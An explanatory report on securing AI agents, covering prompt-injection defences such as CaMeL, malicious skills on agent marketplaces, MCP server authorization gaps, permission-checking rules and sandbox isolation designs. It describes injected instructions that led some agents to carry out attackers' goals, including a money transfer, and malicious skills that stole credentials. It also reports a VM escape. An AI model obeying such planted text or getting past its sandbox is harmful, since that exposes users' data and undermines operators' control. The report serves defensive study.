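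The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among sub-agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against ordinary CaMeL were boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, the extra separation lowered task success by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. These tests used the fixed programs without any policy on where data may go, so they don't measure how well multi-CaMeL would stop leaks within a planned step.

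Nearly all of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. For a developer using a recent model, the small gain in security against these attacks may not justify a 13-point drop in task success. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapted their wording have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. The drop is easier to justify for an agent that moves money than for one that writes README files.

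### Work that doesn't divide cleanly

The most serious objection is that many tasks can't be planned before the agent starts reading. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo hides this problem, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues count about 20 of the tasks in a broader category, those whose steps or answer depend on what a tool returns. A program with branches can handle some of those without a change of plan, so the two counts are compatible.

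AgentDyn has 60 tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, and no attack succeeded either. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 53% and attacks succeeded in 38% of cases. DRIFT, a system that makes an initial plan but can approve departures from it, completed 30% with GPT-4o and let through fewer than 1% of attacks. Li, Wen and colleagues chose tasks that CaMeL's design excludes, so its zero reflects a limit of the design but doesn't measure how often users would run into it. The models were also fairly old. Foerster and colleagues' branching plans kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on computer tasks, so a planner can anticipate much, but far from everything.

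Documentation is a difficult case because it consists largely of instructions. If the page tells users to install a compiler first, the agent should follow that advice in its test and repeat it in the README. A fixed plan can include a step that runs whatever commands the quarantined model extracted, provided that the step has no access to anything worth stealing. But the plan can't easily adapt to a note that the instructions have moved to another site. Requests that leave the action to outside text, such as "do what this email asks", are harder still. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found vague requests the most vulnerable to adaptive attacks, although some defenses that restrict the agent's actions still gave protection.

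Some jobs require an agent to read untrusted text, access private data and send messages, however a developer divides the work. To answer a customer's question about a bill, an agent has to read a stranger's message, look up private records and send a reply. Separate stages can restrict the lookup to that customer's account and the reply to the address on file, but the reply still contains private data, and the untrusted text can still influence it. ChainCaps handles necessary exceptions with a signed token that permits one particular transfer once. Someone has to decide when to issue the token, and that person has the same limited attention and information as anyone who approves an agent's actions.

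## Does a declared permission limit what a tool or skill can do?

In AgentBound and ChainCaps, a program enforces the permissions declared in a manifest. Most skills and tool servers have no such program, and the agent runs them with whatever access it already has.

People disagree about how useful a declaration is in that case. Li and colleagues argue that it protects nobody unless every agent that loads the skill is required to enforce it. Others would have a scanner or reviewer check the code against the declaration before installation. Developers who sandbox the whole computer may see no need for a declaration, since their sandbox sets the same limits regardless of what a skill's author wrote.

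### What the user approves and what the skill gets

Li and colleagues write *A* for all actions open to an agent, such as opening files, contacting websites and starting programs, and *D* for the actions a skill declares in its description and header. A user who installs the skill approves *D* and any instructions they read, but the skill can then direct the agent to do anything in *A*. The consent gap is the set of actions in *A* but not in *D*. For the README skill, *D* might cover reading the repository, fetching documentation and writing one file. On a laptop without a sandbox, *A* also includes reading the user's private keys and sending them to any address.

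The user's approval of a skill applies to every later session and covers both reversible and irreversible actions. It still applies after the skill changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity rather than to one version of its files. An attacker who takes over an author's account can use all the approvals users gave to that author's skills.

In December 2025, the security research team Cato CTRL showed that a skill can do more than it declares, using one presented as a GIF maker. Its script downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files while returning normal output to the agent. A skill can also write to the instruction files that many agents load at the start of each session, such as `AGENTS.md`, so deleting the skill may not undo what it did.

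This analysis describes the skill format, not every agent. Claude Code's permission rules and auto mode may still stop an individual action, and a sandbox makes *A* smaller, but none of these depends on what the skill declared.

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, had binding declarations. Each plugin's manifest listed remote operations, and the model could request only those. The code ran on the plugin provider's servers, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. Li and colleagues call plugins the only widely deployed extension mechanism whose manifest limited what the extension could do. A list of remote calls is much easier to enforce than written instructions that an agent carries out with a shell. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the programming that plugins required and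 partly to their inability to express procedures with many steps.

### A field that one program reads and another ignores

The skill format has an optional header field, `allowed-tools`, where an author can list the tools a skill uses. Claude Code applies the field when deciding whether to authorize a tool call. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit for building other agents, doesn't read it, so the skill gets whatever tools the developer's program provides. Both conform to the specification, which defines what an author may write in the field but not how an agent must use it.

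Suppose the README skill's author lists only tools for reading and writing files. A security team reviews the skill in Claude Code and approves it partly because of that list. The company then installs the skill in an agent that was built with the SDK and also has a shell. Li and colleagues argue that the team would have been better informed with no list at all, because this one gave them false confidence. They infer the risk from the two products' documentation and cite no attack that exploited it.

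Even when an agent reads the field, the field only pre-approves tools, which is less than its name suggests. An agent could follow it exactly just by skipping some approval prompts.

### Judging a sandbox without a declaration

Li and colleagues also think that sandboxes are weaker because skills don't have to declare what they need. A developer can confine a skill, but without that declaration neither the developer nor an auditing program can tell whether the confinement is adequate.

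A sandbox that contains no private data can't leak any, whatever the skill needs, and anyone can check that the data isn't there. The lack of a declaration matters more for the access a developer does grant. If the README skill contacts four websites during a test, the developer has no statement from its author about whether the fourth was necessary. The developer could start with no access and add permissions as tasks fail, but an agent's steps vary from run to run, so a month of successful runs wouldn't establish that the list was complete or that every entry on it was needed.

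Monitoring has the same difficulty. In February 2026, the security company Mitiga published a skill that looked like a testing utility but copied a developer's codebase to an outside server in four interactions. The audit log stayed empty, but Li and colleagues point out that a fuller log might not have helped, because the agent only read files and used the network, as it does in normal work. A monitor would need a description of which files and addresses the skill should use.

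### What the skill scans counted

The most cited evidence that skills are risky is *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analyzed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates, very short files and skills whose source had disappeared. A rule-based scanner and a set of text classifiers selected 12,847 candidates. A language model then flagged 8,126 of these, or 26.1% of all the skills analyzed, for at least one of 14 risk patterns. Because the model's results varied between runs and prompt wordings, the researchers put the true share between 23% and 30%.

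A skill can be flagged for any of 14 patterns, which range from code that collects passwords to a script that doesn't specify exact versions of the packages it installs, and a flag doesn't mean that the skill has harmed anyone. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malice, carelessness and code that is merely risky, and acknowledge that their method can't reliably separate them. Legitimate security-testing tools trigger many of the same rules as malware.

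To measure the scanner's error rate, two researchers labeled 200 skills by hand. The scanner flagged 60, 52 of them correctly, and missed 11 that the researchers considered vulnerable. The researchers initially disagreed about 34 of the 200, mostly where the same code could have been a normal function or an attack.

The study also reports that 5.2% of skills had a high-severity pattern "strongly suggesting malicious intent". But the researchers set each pattern's severity in advance and applied it to every skill with that pattern. Studies that tried to confirm malice found very different rates. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a scan that confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%) as malicious. The security company Koi Security identified 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%) on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw.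 Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's higher estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed in the platform's first weeks were malicious.

| Skills examined | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 31,132 from two marketplaces, December 2025 | At least one of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| The same skills | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| 2,857 on ClawHub, about February 1, 2026 | Skills identified as malicious | 11.9% |
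| 98,380 from several platforms, by February 2026 | Skills confirmed as malicious | 0.16% |

The ClawHub figure is high because the marketplace was under attack at the time. In the larger collection, about one skill in 600 was confirmed malware, which is still a serious rate for someone who installs dozens.

Liu and colleagues also found that only 11.5% of the skills contained scripts. The rest contained only instructions, so any harmful action would be carried out with the agent's own tools. Any limit on those skills would have to apply to the agent itself, because they have no scripts to sandbox.

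### Two campaigns and a changed web page

The attack on ClawHub, known as ClawHavoc, began in late January 2026. Reported totals differ because researchers counted at different times. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from this campaign. The company reported 824 by mid-February, when the marketplace had grown beyond 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT, another security team, searched the marketplace's history and found at least 1,184, which it traced to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker needed only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub.

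Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign on a different marketplace, skills.sh. The attacker copied the source code and skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar account name. The copies were harmless when they appeared on July 5, but on July 11 the attacker added a setup document that led agents to run a credential-stealing program. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and agents opened the setup document only when they needed to install Paperclip.

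By August 2, the marketplace displayed more than 1.7 million installations for this family of skills. That total isn't a count of victims, because it combines related skills, includes repeat installations by the same user, and starts six days before the skills became malicious. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people lost data. The skills stayed up for three weeks before the hosting companies removed them, within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, and copies may remain on users' machines. The attacker had also published two packages on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, but people there spotted each one within two hours.

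Binding declarations would have made both campaigns harder. If agents confined each skill to what it declared, a GIF converter would have to request access to the user's private keys before it could steal them, and some users would notice. But attackers write the declarations, so they can request permissions that fit the skill's stated purpose. The July skills were supposed to install software, which plausibly needs network access and permission to run programs. A user who had mistaken the fake account for the real one might well have approved a similar-looking web address too.

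Li and colleagues also propose tying each approval to a hash, a short code computed from the skill's files that changes whenever the files do. An edit like the one on July 11 would then require new approval. Users might tire of approving every update, so Li and colleagues suggest asking them only when a change is large enough to matter.

A skill's hash doesn't cover material outside the skill. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents with a skill whose own files contained nothing malicious. The skill sent agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and they changed the page after the skill passed review. Every scanner they tried had cleared the skill, and its hash would have stayed the same. They also found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about 12%, rely on outside instructions that could change in this way.

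### Checking a skill before it runs

Before a skill is installed, Bhardwaj's SkillFortify analyzes its contents to work out what access it could use, and compares this with the access it declares. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes can't exceed its declaration, but the proof covers only the behavior that the analysis models. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall score of 96.15%, which combines false alarms and misses, implies that it missed about 20 of the malicious ones.

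The qualification about modeled behavior matters a great deal for skills. A program can trace which files a script opens, but Li and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to work out everything a page of instructions might lead an agent to do. With Air Security's skill, no check before installation could have found the harmful instructions, because they didn't exist yet. Bhardwaj also reports that tracking how information flows through a skill caught nothing on this benchmark that simple pattern matching had missed.

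### Servers that can't tell callers apart

A permission is granted to a particular caller, so a tool server can enforce it only if the server identifies who is calling. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) examined 6,137 MCP servers to see whether they do. The study's program traces the code that handles each tool call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, and looks for an authorization check that applies to that particular call. If the code doesn't give a clear answer, the program starts the server and makes the call.

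It classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Some made no check. Others checked once and reused the result for every later call, regardless of who made the call. For example, some servers log in to the messaging service Slack with a privileged token when they start. Such a server becomes a confused deputy, because anyone who can reach it can read or post messages without having the token, and Slack can't distinguish these requests from legitimate ones.

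Of the servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 35% were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer. Huang and colleagues blame the servers' developers rather than the MCP specification. The specification allows a server to reuse an authorization but doesn't define which callers that authorization should cover.

The total may be off, because in tests on a sample the program missed 8% to 10% of authorization checks and reported some that weren't there. The published breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers, so 737 of the 6,137 appear in neither group. The researchers also tested local servers through a network proxy, although on a user's machine such a server may take calls only from the application that started it. A missing check matters much less there than on a server open to the internet.

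### What agents do with the access they have

Even a perfectly enforced permission doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it gives. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud computers, email, files and code. They generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed between five and six tools on average, and planted 50 generated malicious instructions in material the agents would read. With no added defenses, the attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time across four models. The rate was 90.6% when the agent chose each step as it went and 79.1% when it made a plan first.

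Newer models can be far more resistant than the ones Zhang and colleagues tested, which were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3. When Liu planted instructions in 24 AgentDojo tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol encountered them in 141 of 144 sessions and never attempted to follow them. DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out the attacker's goal in four sessions, including a transfer of money to the attacker. The two sets of attacks differ, so the gap between 84.8% and zero doesn't measure progress exactly, but it does mean that 84.8% is a poor estimate for a current leading model.

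When Liu repeated the tasks with a program that checked every call against a list of grants, DeepSeek again made calls that served the attacker's goals, and the program blocked all ten. This worked because the grants named only the recipients and targets the task required, so a grant to send money to the landlord didn't cover a transfer to anyone else.

### Eight rules in two places

Liu's main experiment asks whether such checks have to sit in one central program. The experiment defines eight rules:

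1. Text, including a tool's description, never grants authority.
2. An approval counts only if a matching grant exists.
3. The system works out which resource a call would really use and doesn't rely on the caller's account of it.
4. A grant belongs to an authenticated caller, who may be another user's delegate.
5. The operation and the resource must fall within a grant that is still in force.
6. In an explicit transfer, labeled data may go only to a destination that accepts its label.
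7. Every refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
8. Each request must have the required protocol information, and an approval works once, for the request that prompted it.

Liu enforced the rules in two separately written systems. One is a central runtime that manages every task and stored value. The other divides the checks between a gateway, which identifies the caller and validates approvals, and the service behind it, which checks the grants. Liu ran both on 18 scripted violations and 25 legitimate workflows, alongside weaker configurations:

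| Configuration | Violations that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate workflows completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on execution | 18 | 25 |
| Ownership checks, scanners and approval prompts, all approved | 11 | 24 |
| The same, with high-risk prompts declined | 3, and 1 unclear | 14 |
| Central runtime with the eight rules | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway and service with the eight rules | 0 | 25 |

The weaker configurations show why an approval prompt can't replace a grant. When every prompt was approved, most violations went through. Declining the high-risk prompts stopped most violations but also blocked 11 legitimate workflows. The ownership check also rejected a user who had permission to read a colleague's note, because it tested only who owned the note.

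Liu then removed checks from the central runtime one at a time. Six more violations succeeded without the check for a matching grant, and two more without the check on who owns a stored value. Removing the log allowed no additional violations but left less evidence. The results suggest that the checks matter more than where they are located.

These results don't show that either system would stop every real attack. Liu wrote both systems and built the test cases around the same eight rules, so a perfect score shows only that both systems follow those rules. Liu's design also depends on the adapter, the code that connects each tool to the system, accurately declaring what access a call needs and which resource it will use. A malicious adapter running in the same process could change the grants. The rules therefore limit what an agent can ask a tool to do, while a container like AgentBound's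 limits what the tool's own code can do. A developer who trusts neither the agent nor the tool's code needs both the rules and a container.

Agents also lose some flexibility under narrow grants. On tasks with no attack, they completed 68 of 69 sessions (99%) without checks and 119 of 135 (88%) with one of the two systems. Liu took the grants from the benchmark's reference solutions, which no administrator would have for real work. The checks took very little time, with the central runtime adding about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file.

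### Data that travels as an ordinary argument

The sixth rule applies only when an agent uses the system's explicit transfer function. Suppose an agent may read a confidential note and write to a shared file that shouldn't contain personal data. If it uses that function to transfer the note, the system compares the note's label with the destination and refuses. If the agent instead reads the note and includes the text in a normal write request, both calls match a grant, and the text has no label. Both of Liu's systems allowed this.

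As a remedy, Liu tested sealed reads, in which the agent receives a handle for the confidential note instead of its text. The agent can pass the handle to a permitted destination, and the system checks the note's label when it does. In tests with real MCP servers, this stopped the leak without blocking unrelated work, which a budget for the whole session had failed to do. But the agent could no longer show the note to a user who was entitled to read it. Sealing also didn't help when the agent had learned the secret from another source, and every system Liu tested released the data when the data's label was missing or wrong.

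The label is itself a declaration. The program enforces it reliably, but someone still has to attach the right one.

### Policies that fail silently

Even a sound policy gives an organization no protection if the program meant to enforce it never loads it. GitHub lets companies govern its Copilot coding assistant with `managed-settings.json`. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot downloads the file each time a user signs in, refreshes it hourly, and gives its supported settings priority over the user's own. The file can control which plugins developers install and whether they may bypass approval prompts. Two newer settings, listed in GitHub's *Copilot on web expands conversation controls*, determine which MCP servers Copilot may run.

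On September 25, 2026, GitHub released a validator for these files. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A misplaced comma could therefore remove a restriction while the file still appeared to be in force. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted deny by default to expose this kind of failure. If Copilot had refused to run without a valid policy, developers would soon have complained.

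Convective notes that Copilot's local sandbox, released two days earlier, does stop with an error if it can't apply its limits. But the sandbox doesn't cover Copilot's cloud sessions or remote machines. A policy can also leave some programs uncovered. `managed-settings.json` became generally available on July 1, but GitHub (2026) didn't announce until July 27 that it also governed the Copilot app and cloud agent. GitHub warned then that any program outside the policy is a gap. Convective advises testing a policy after every change by having the agent attempt something forbidden.

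### What would settle the question

A declared permission limits a tool or skill only if a program enforces it. The Agent SDK, for example, does not enforce `allowed-tools`, so that declaration limits nothing there. It is not yet known how much protection people would gain if every agent had to enforce declarations.

A conformance test could provide part of the answer. Li and colleagues propose a shared test suite that checks whether each agent honors each security-related field in a skill. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the specification, could adopt such a suite, but its members build their own agents and would have to agree to be bound by the results. With a suite in place, users could know before installing a skill which of its declarations take effect.

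To measure how much enforcement protects users, researchers would need to compare the same skills in ordinary use, in agents that enforce the skills' declarations and in agents that don't. The most informative cases would be malicious skills whose attackers wrote the declarations themselves, which the AgentBound tests left out. If users usually approved the broad access these skills requested, enforcement would mainly protect them from careless authors and from legitimate tools that someone later hijacked. Enforcement would also stop much of the malware that ClawHavoc spread if most users rejected requests such as a GIF converter asking for private keys.

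## How strong must the isolation be, and what belongs inside it?

Suppose the documentation agent tests its installation instructions, and one of the packages contains hostile code. The sandbox can fail to protect the user in two ways. The code might exploit a flaw in the software that forms the boundary, or it might print a message that gets the model to act through a part of the agent outside the boundary, such as a tool server. Stronger isolation helps only against the first. A developer therefore has to decide both how strong the boundary should be and which parts of the agent go inside it.

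### What confined code shares with the host

A program reaches files and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. A flaw in the kernel may let a program get past the kernel's checks. The main kinds of isolation differ in how much of the host's software the confined code can send requests to.

| Isolation | What the code inside still shares with the host | What a flaw could expose |
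|---|---|---|
| Kernel rules on one process (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp) | The kernel, the installed programs and any files the rules permit | The whole host, if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the developer mounts | The host and every other container on it |
| gVisor | The kernel, but the code's requests go to gVisor's own kernel first | gVisor's process, and the host only through a further flaw |
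| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | The processor, the part of the host's kernel that runs VMs, and a few simulated devices | The program that runs the microVM, or the host if the flaw is in its kernel |
| Full VM, such as one run by QEMU | The same, with many more simulated devices | The same, with more code in which a flaw could occur |

The macOS kernel includes Seatbelt, and the Linux kernel includes Landlock and seccomp. Landlock limits the files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp limits the system calls it can make. Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that uses some of the same kernel features as containers to start another program with a reduced view of the machine.

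gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls itself where it can. An attacker who finds a flaw in it still has to get past the real kernel.

Because a virtual machine has its own kernel, a flaw in that kernel exposes only the VM. To reach the host, an attacker has to go through the hypervisor, the software that runs the VM. On Linux, part of the hypervisor is usually KVM, a component of the host's kernel. The rest is an ordinary program, such as QEMU or Firecracker, that simulates the VM's hardware. *CVE-2026-1386*, a security notice from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes Firecracker's "jailer", which restricts that program in case someone breaks out of the VM, and discloses a flaw in the jailer that could, in some circumstances, let a user overwrite files on the host.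 AWS's services were unaffected because they restrict access to the host and to the jailer's folder.

Choosing a full VM over a microVM doesn't strengthen the isolation. QEMU simulates disks, graphics and network cards so that ordinary operating systems run unchanged, and each simulated device has to process input from inside the VM. According to *QEMU escape mitigations*, a discussion among server administrators, most past escapes from QEMU with KVM used flaws in the QEMU program, which simulates most of the devices. QEMU's security documentation therefore requires that this program run as an unprivileged user, so that taking it over doesn't immediately give an attacker control of the host.

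Kernel rules and VMs are also hard to rank against each other. Prasakis (2026) states in *SideKernel*, a paper about a sandbox for Mac users, that containers isolate less strongly than microVMs, but does not rank Seatbelt against microVMs because the answer depends on what the attacker can do. A strict Seatbelt rule that hides the user's private keys may protect them better than a VM with the whole home folder mounted.

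### How Sandlock divides the work

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, which can give each stage of a pipeline its own limits, uses only kernel rules and a small supervising process. Users can run it without administrator rights, and they don't have to build a container image. It handles a command as follows:

1. Before the command starts, Sandlock converts every rule whose answer it already knows into kernel rules. Landlock enforces those on files, network ports and communication between processes, and seccomp refuses other risky system calls.
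2. Some decisions depend on details that appear only while the command runs, such as which website it wants to contact. For these, seccomp pauses the command and notifies the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox.
3. The supervisor allows the action, refuses it or performs it on the command's behalf.
4. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the action.

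The supervisor copies the address from the program's memory, checks the copy, and uses the copy to make the connection itself. This prevents a common kind of error. If the supervisor checked the address in the program's memory and then let the program continue, another part of the program could change the address before the kernel used it.

The supervisor can also change the limits partway through. When the documentation agent tests its instructions, the installation step needs the network, but the tests that follow may not. A developer can have the supervisor remove network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn that recognizing a program by its name isn't a security boundary, because hostile code can rename or replace a program. The supervisor uses the name only as a signal to tighten the limits, which the kernel and network rules then enforce whatever the program is called.

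Sandlock can also hold back file changes by writing them to a separate layer, where the user can review them before keeping or discarding them. The documentation agent's user could confirm that only `README.md` had changed. Sandlock can't take back a message the agent has already sent over the network.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of these limits, and all gave the expected result. For example, Sandlock blocked reads outside the permitted folders and connections to addresses that weren't on the list. The checks show that the rules work as written, but they don't measure how well Sandlock resists deliberate attack. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws, and they recommend a microVM for machines that run hostile code from many customers.

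### What isolation costs in time

An agent may run dozens of short commands in one task, so the time a sandbox takes to start can add up. Wang and Zheng compare these approximate start-up times, and the last column multiplies them by 50 commands:

| Isolation | One start | 50 commands, each in a new sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 0.3 s |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms | 1.5 s |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 5 s |
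| gVisor | 200 ms | 10 s |
| Rootless Docker | 300 ms | 15 s |

They timed Sandlock on their own six-core computer. They also timed ordinary Docker, which runs with administrator rights, and found it about 44 times slower. They don't explain how they obtained the figures for the other tools, so those are better read as rough indications than as results of a controlled comparison.

How much 15 seconds matters depends on how long the model takes. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company and puts a model's response time at 0.5 to 3 seconds. If each of the 50 commands needs one response, the model takes 25 to 150 seconds in total. New Docker containers would then add 10% to 60% to the wait, and Sandlock would add about 1% at most.

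Most of this start-up time disappears if the agent keeps one environment open, because it starts only once. A Firecracker microVM that runs all 50 commands would take 0.1 seconds to start, less than the 0.3 seconds for 50 new Sandlock sandboxes. The hosted services from OpenAI and Google already keep an environment between commands, and the technology site Noqta reports that AWS introduced microVM sessions of up to eight hours in June 2026. Start-up time is therefore a reason to avoid creating a new container for every command, but only a weak reason to avoid containers or VMs in general.

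Commands that share a VM are less isolated from each other, because a hostile package installed by one command can still be running during later ones. A developer can restore some of that isolation by running each command in its own lighter sandbox inside the VM. Anthropic supports this for Claude Code, although its sandbox needs a weaker mode to run inside some containers.

Isolation can also slow down a program while it runs. In tests, Redis, a widely used database, handled as many requests in Sandlock as with no sandbox, within normal variation, and about 76% as many in Docker. The typical round trip for network messages that had to pass through Sandlock's supervisor rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

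Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and makes reading a file from start to finish 20% to 40% slower. Maiti considers this acceptable because the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. It might not be acceptable for a coding agent that compiles a large project, because much of that work is reading files. Maiti's figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the paper includes no benchmark results to support them and describes the gVisor setup as the target of a migration still under way.

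### Why many people don't use a sandbox

Even a sandbox that starts in a few milliseconds doesn't protect people who find it too much trouble to use. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Among these agent users, 26 (38%) currently ran their agents in an isolated environment, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done so. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the share using isolation to be lower among developers in general. But seven of the 35 who had never used an isolated environment said their agent's built-in sandboxing was enough, so some of them may have been using a sandbox without counting it.

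Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, the most common reason, and nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, the main difficulties were setting up tools and logins again, getting network connections to work and sharing files with the host. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

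SideKernel is Prasakis's attempt to remove these obstacles. It starts a microVM on a Mac and shares the current folder with it. A program on the host adds the user's Claude Code credentials to each request, so the login works without being copied into the VM. Packages can carry over to later sessions, and a web server that the agent starts in the VM is automatically reachable from the Mac.

Some of these conveniences weaken the boundary. The agent can delete anything in the shared folder, and hostile code in the VM could offer a malicious service to the host. Prasakis acknowledges both risks and accepts them for usability. SideKernel's network control is also too coarse for the documentation agent. It can only allow all traffic or block everything except the connection to Claude, so the user can't permit only the documentation site.

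Prasakis, who built SideKernel, compared it with four other sandboxes by choosing and scoring 23 tests of useful features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, which is free, each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. A pass shows only that a feature exists, and the results don't show that more people would use a sandbox with these features. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

### Anthropic's three designs

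Anthropic uses different isolation in three of its products, partly because their users differ. The table shows the designs for work on the user's own computer, along with the one claude.ai uses on Anthropic's servers:

| Product | Boundary | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution in claude.ai | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, new for each session | The code that the model runs and its temporary files | The user's computer |
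| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the user's computer | Shell commands and any programs they start | The agent loop, file tools, MCP servers and hooks |
| Claude Cowork, local sessions | A full VM on the user's computer | Shell commands and the code that the model writes | The agent loop, file tools, web fetches and local MCP servers |

On the servers, Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from one another. It spent most of its review effort there on the software it had built around gVisor, reasoning that gVisor had already withstood capable attackers for years. The drawback of running the agent on servers is that it can't work directly with files on the user's computer.

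Claude Code's sandbox starts quickly and lets the agent use the programs a developer already has. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that, by default, a confined command can write only to the current folder and its subfolders but can read almost the whole computer. The user has to add rules to hide files such as private keys. The documentation agent's test could therefore run inside a working sandbox and still read another project's code.

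Claude Code can also run commands without its built-in sandbox when the user expects it to be on. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program isn't installed, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it unless an administrator has changed this setting. If a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, Claude Code may offer to run it outside the sandbox, normally with the user's approval. Administrators can turn this option off.

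Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover file tools, MCP servers or hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. For long unattended work, Anthropic therefore recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a VM or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The runtime uses the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits as the built-in sandbox, so it covers more of the agent but does not make the isolation stronger.

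Putting the whole process inside the sandbox creates another problem, because Claude Code needs to write to some of its own settings. Hostile code that changes those settings may affect a later session that runs without the sandbox. Anthropic advises users to block writes to settings that could be used this way and to review any files they left writable.

### Moving the agent loop out of the VM

Claude Cowork originally ran everything in a virtual machine (VM), including the agent loop. The VM contained the folders the user had shared, and the user's credentials stayed on the host. No program outside the VM could exempt a command from running in it. In Claude Code, by contrast, a program outside the sandbox determines whether each command has to run inside it, so a mistaken approval can let a command run outside the sandbox.

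In the original design, Cowork stopped working completely if the VM failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a local session can now keep using its file and web tools when the VM is unavailable, and only shell commands and other code stop working.

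Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can use. That reasoning is fair for the code, but the file and web tools now run on the host, where Cowork's own permission checks limit them. If those checks contain a mistake, the VM won't stop the tools from doing something they shouldn't.

Anthropic gave up more protection when it moved the local MCP servers out of the VM. It moved them partly to let some reach local databases. The servers had also been hard to audit inside the VM and sometimes broke when Anthropic updated it. On the host, they normally run with the user's full rights. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. If a company allows an untrustworthy server, Cowork's VM doesn't protect against it, however strong the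 VM is.

How well a VM isolates an agent also depends on how much of the host it shares. In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI reported that an agent in a local Claude Cowork session could escape the VM and read files across the user's Mac, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

Cowork now runs sessions on Anthropic's servers by default. Each session has a temporary sandbox that contains both the agent loop and the code it runs. A proxy outside the sandbox controls network access, so code inside can't change the rules. This design restores much of the original separation without making Cowork depend on a VM starting on the user's computer.

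The cloud design has its own drawbacks. Any local file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* notes that the agent can reach the user's files only while the desktop app is open and connected, and that local MCP servers still run on the user's computer. The stronger boundary around the agent loop therefore doesn't confine every tool the loop can call.

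Wherever the loop runs, Cowork keeps login details for outside services out of the sandbox. OpenAI's hosted container and Maiti's design also keep them out. Maiti's team had found 12 keys in one agent's shell settings, where any code running as that agent could have read them. Stronger isolation from the host wouldn't have protected those keys, because they were already inside with the agent.

### Why security software can't see inside

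Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It records which programs run and which files they open, and alerts the security team to suspicious behavior. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent's activity.

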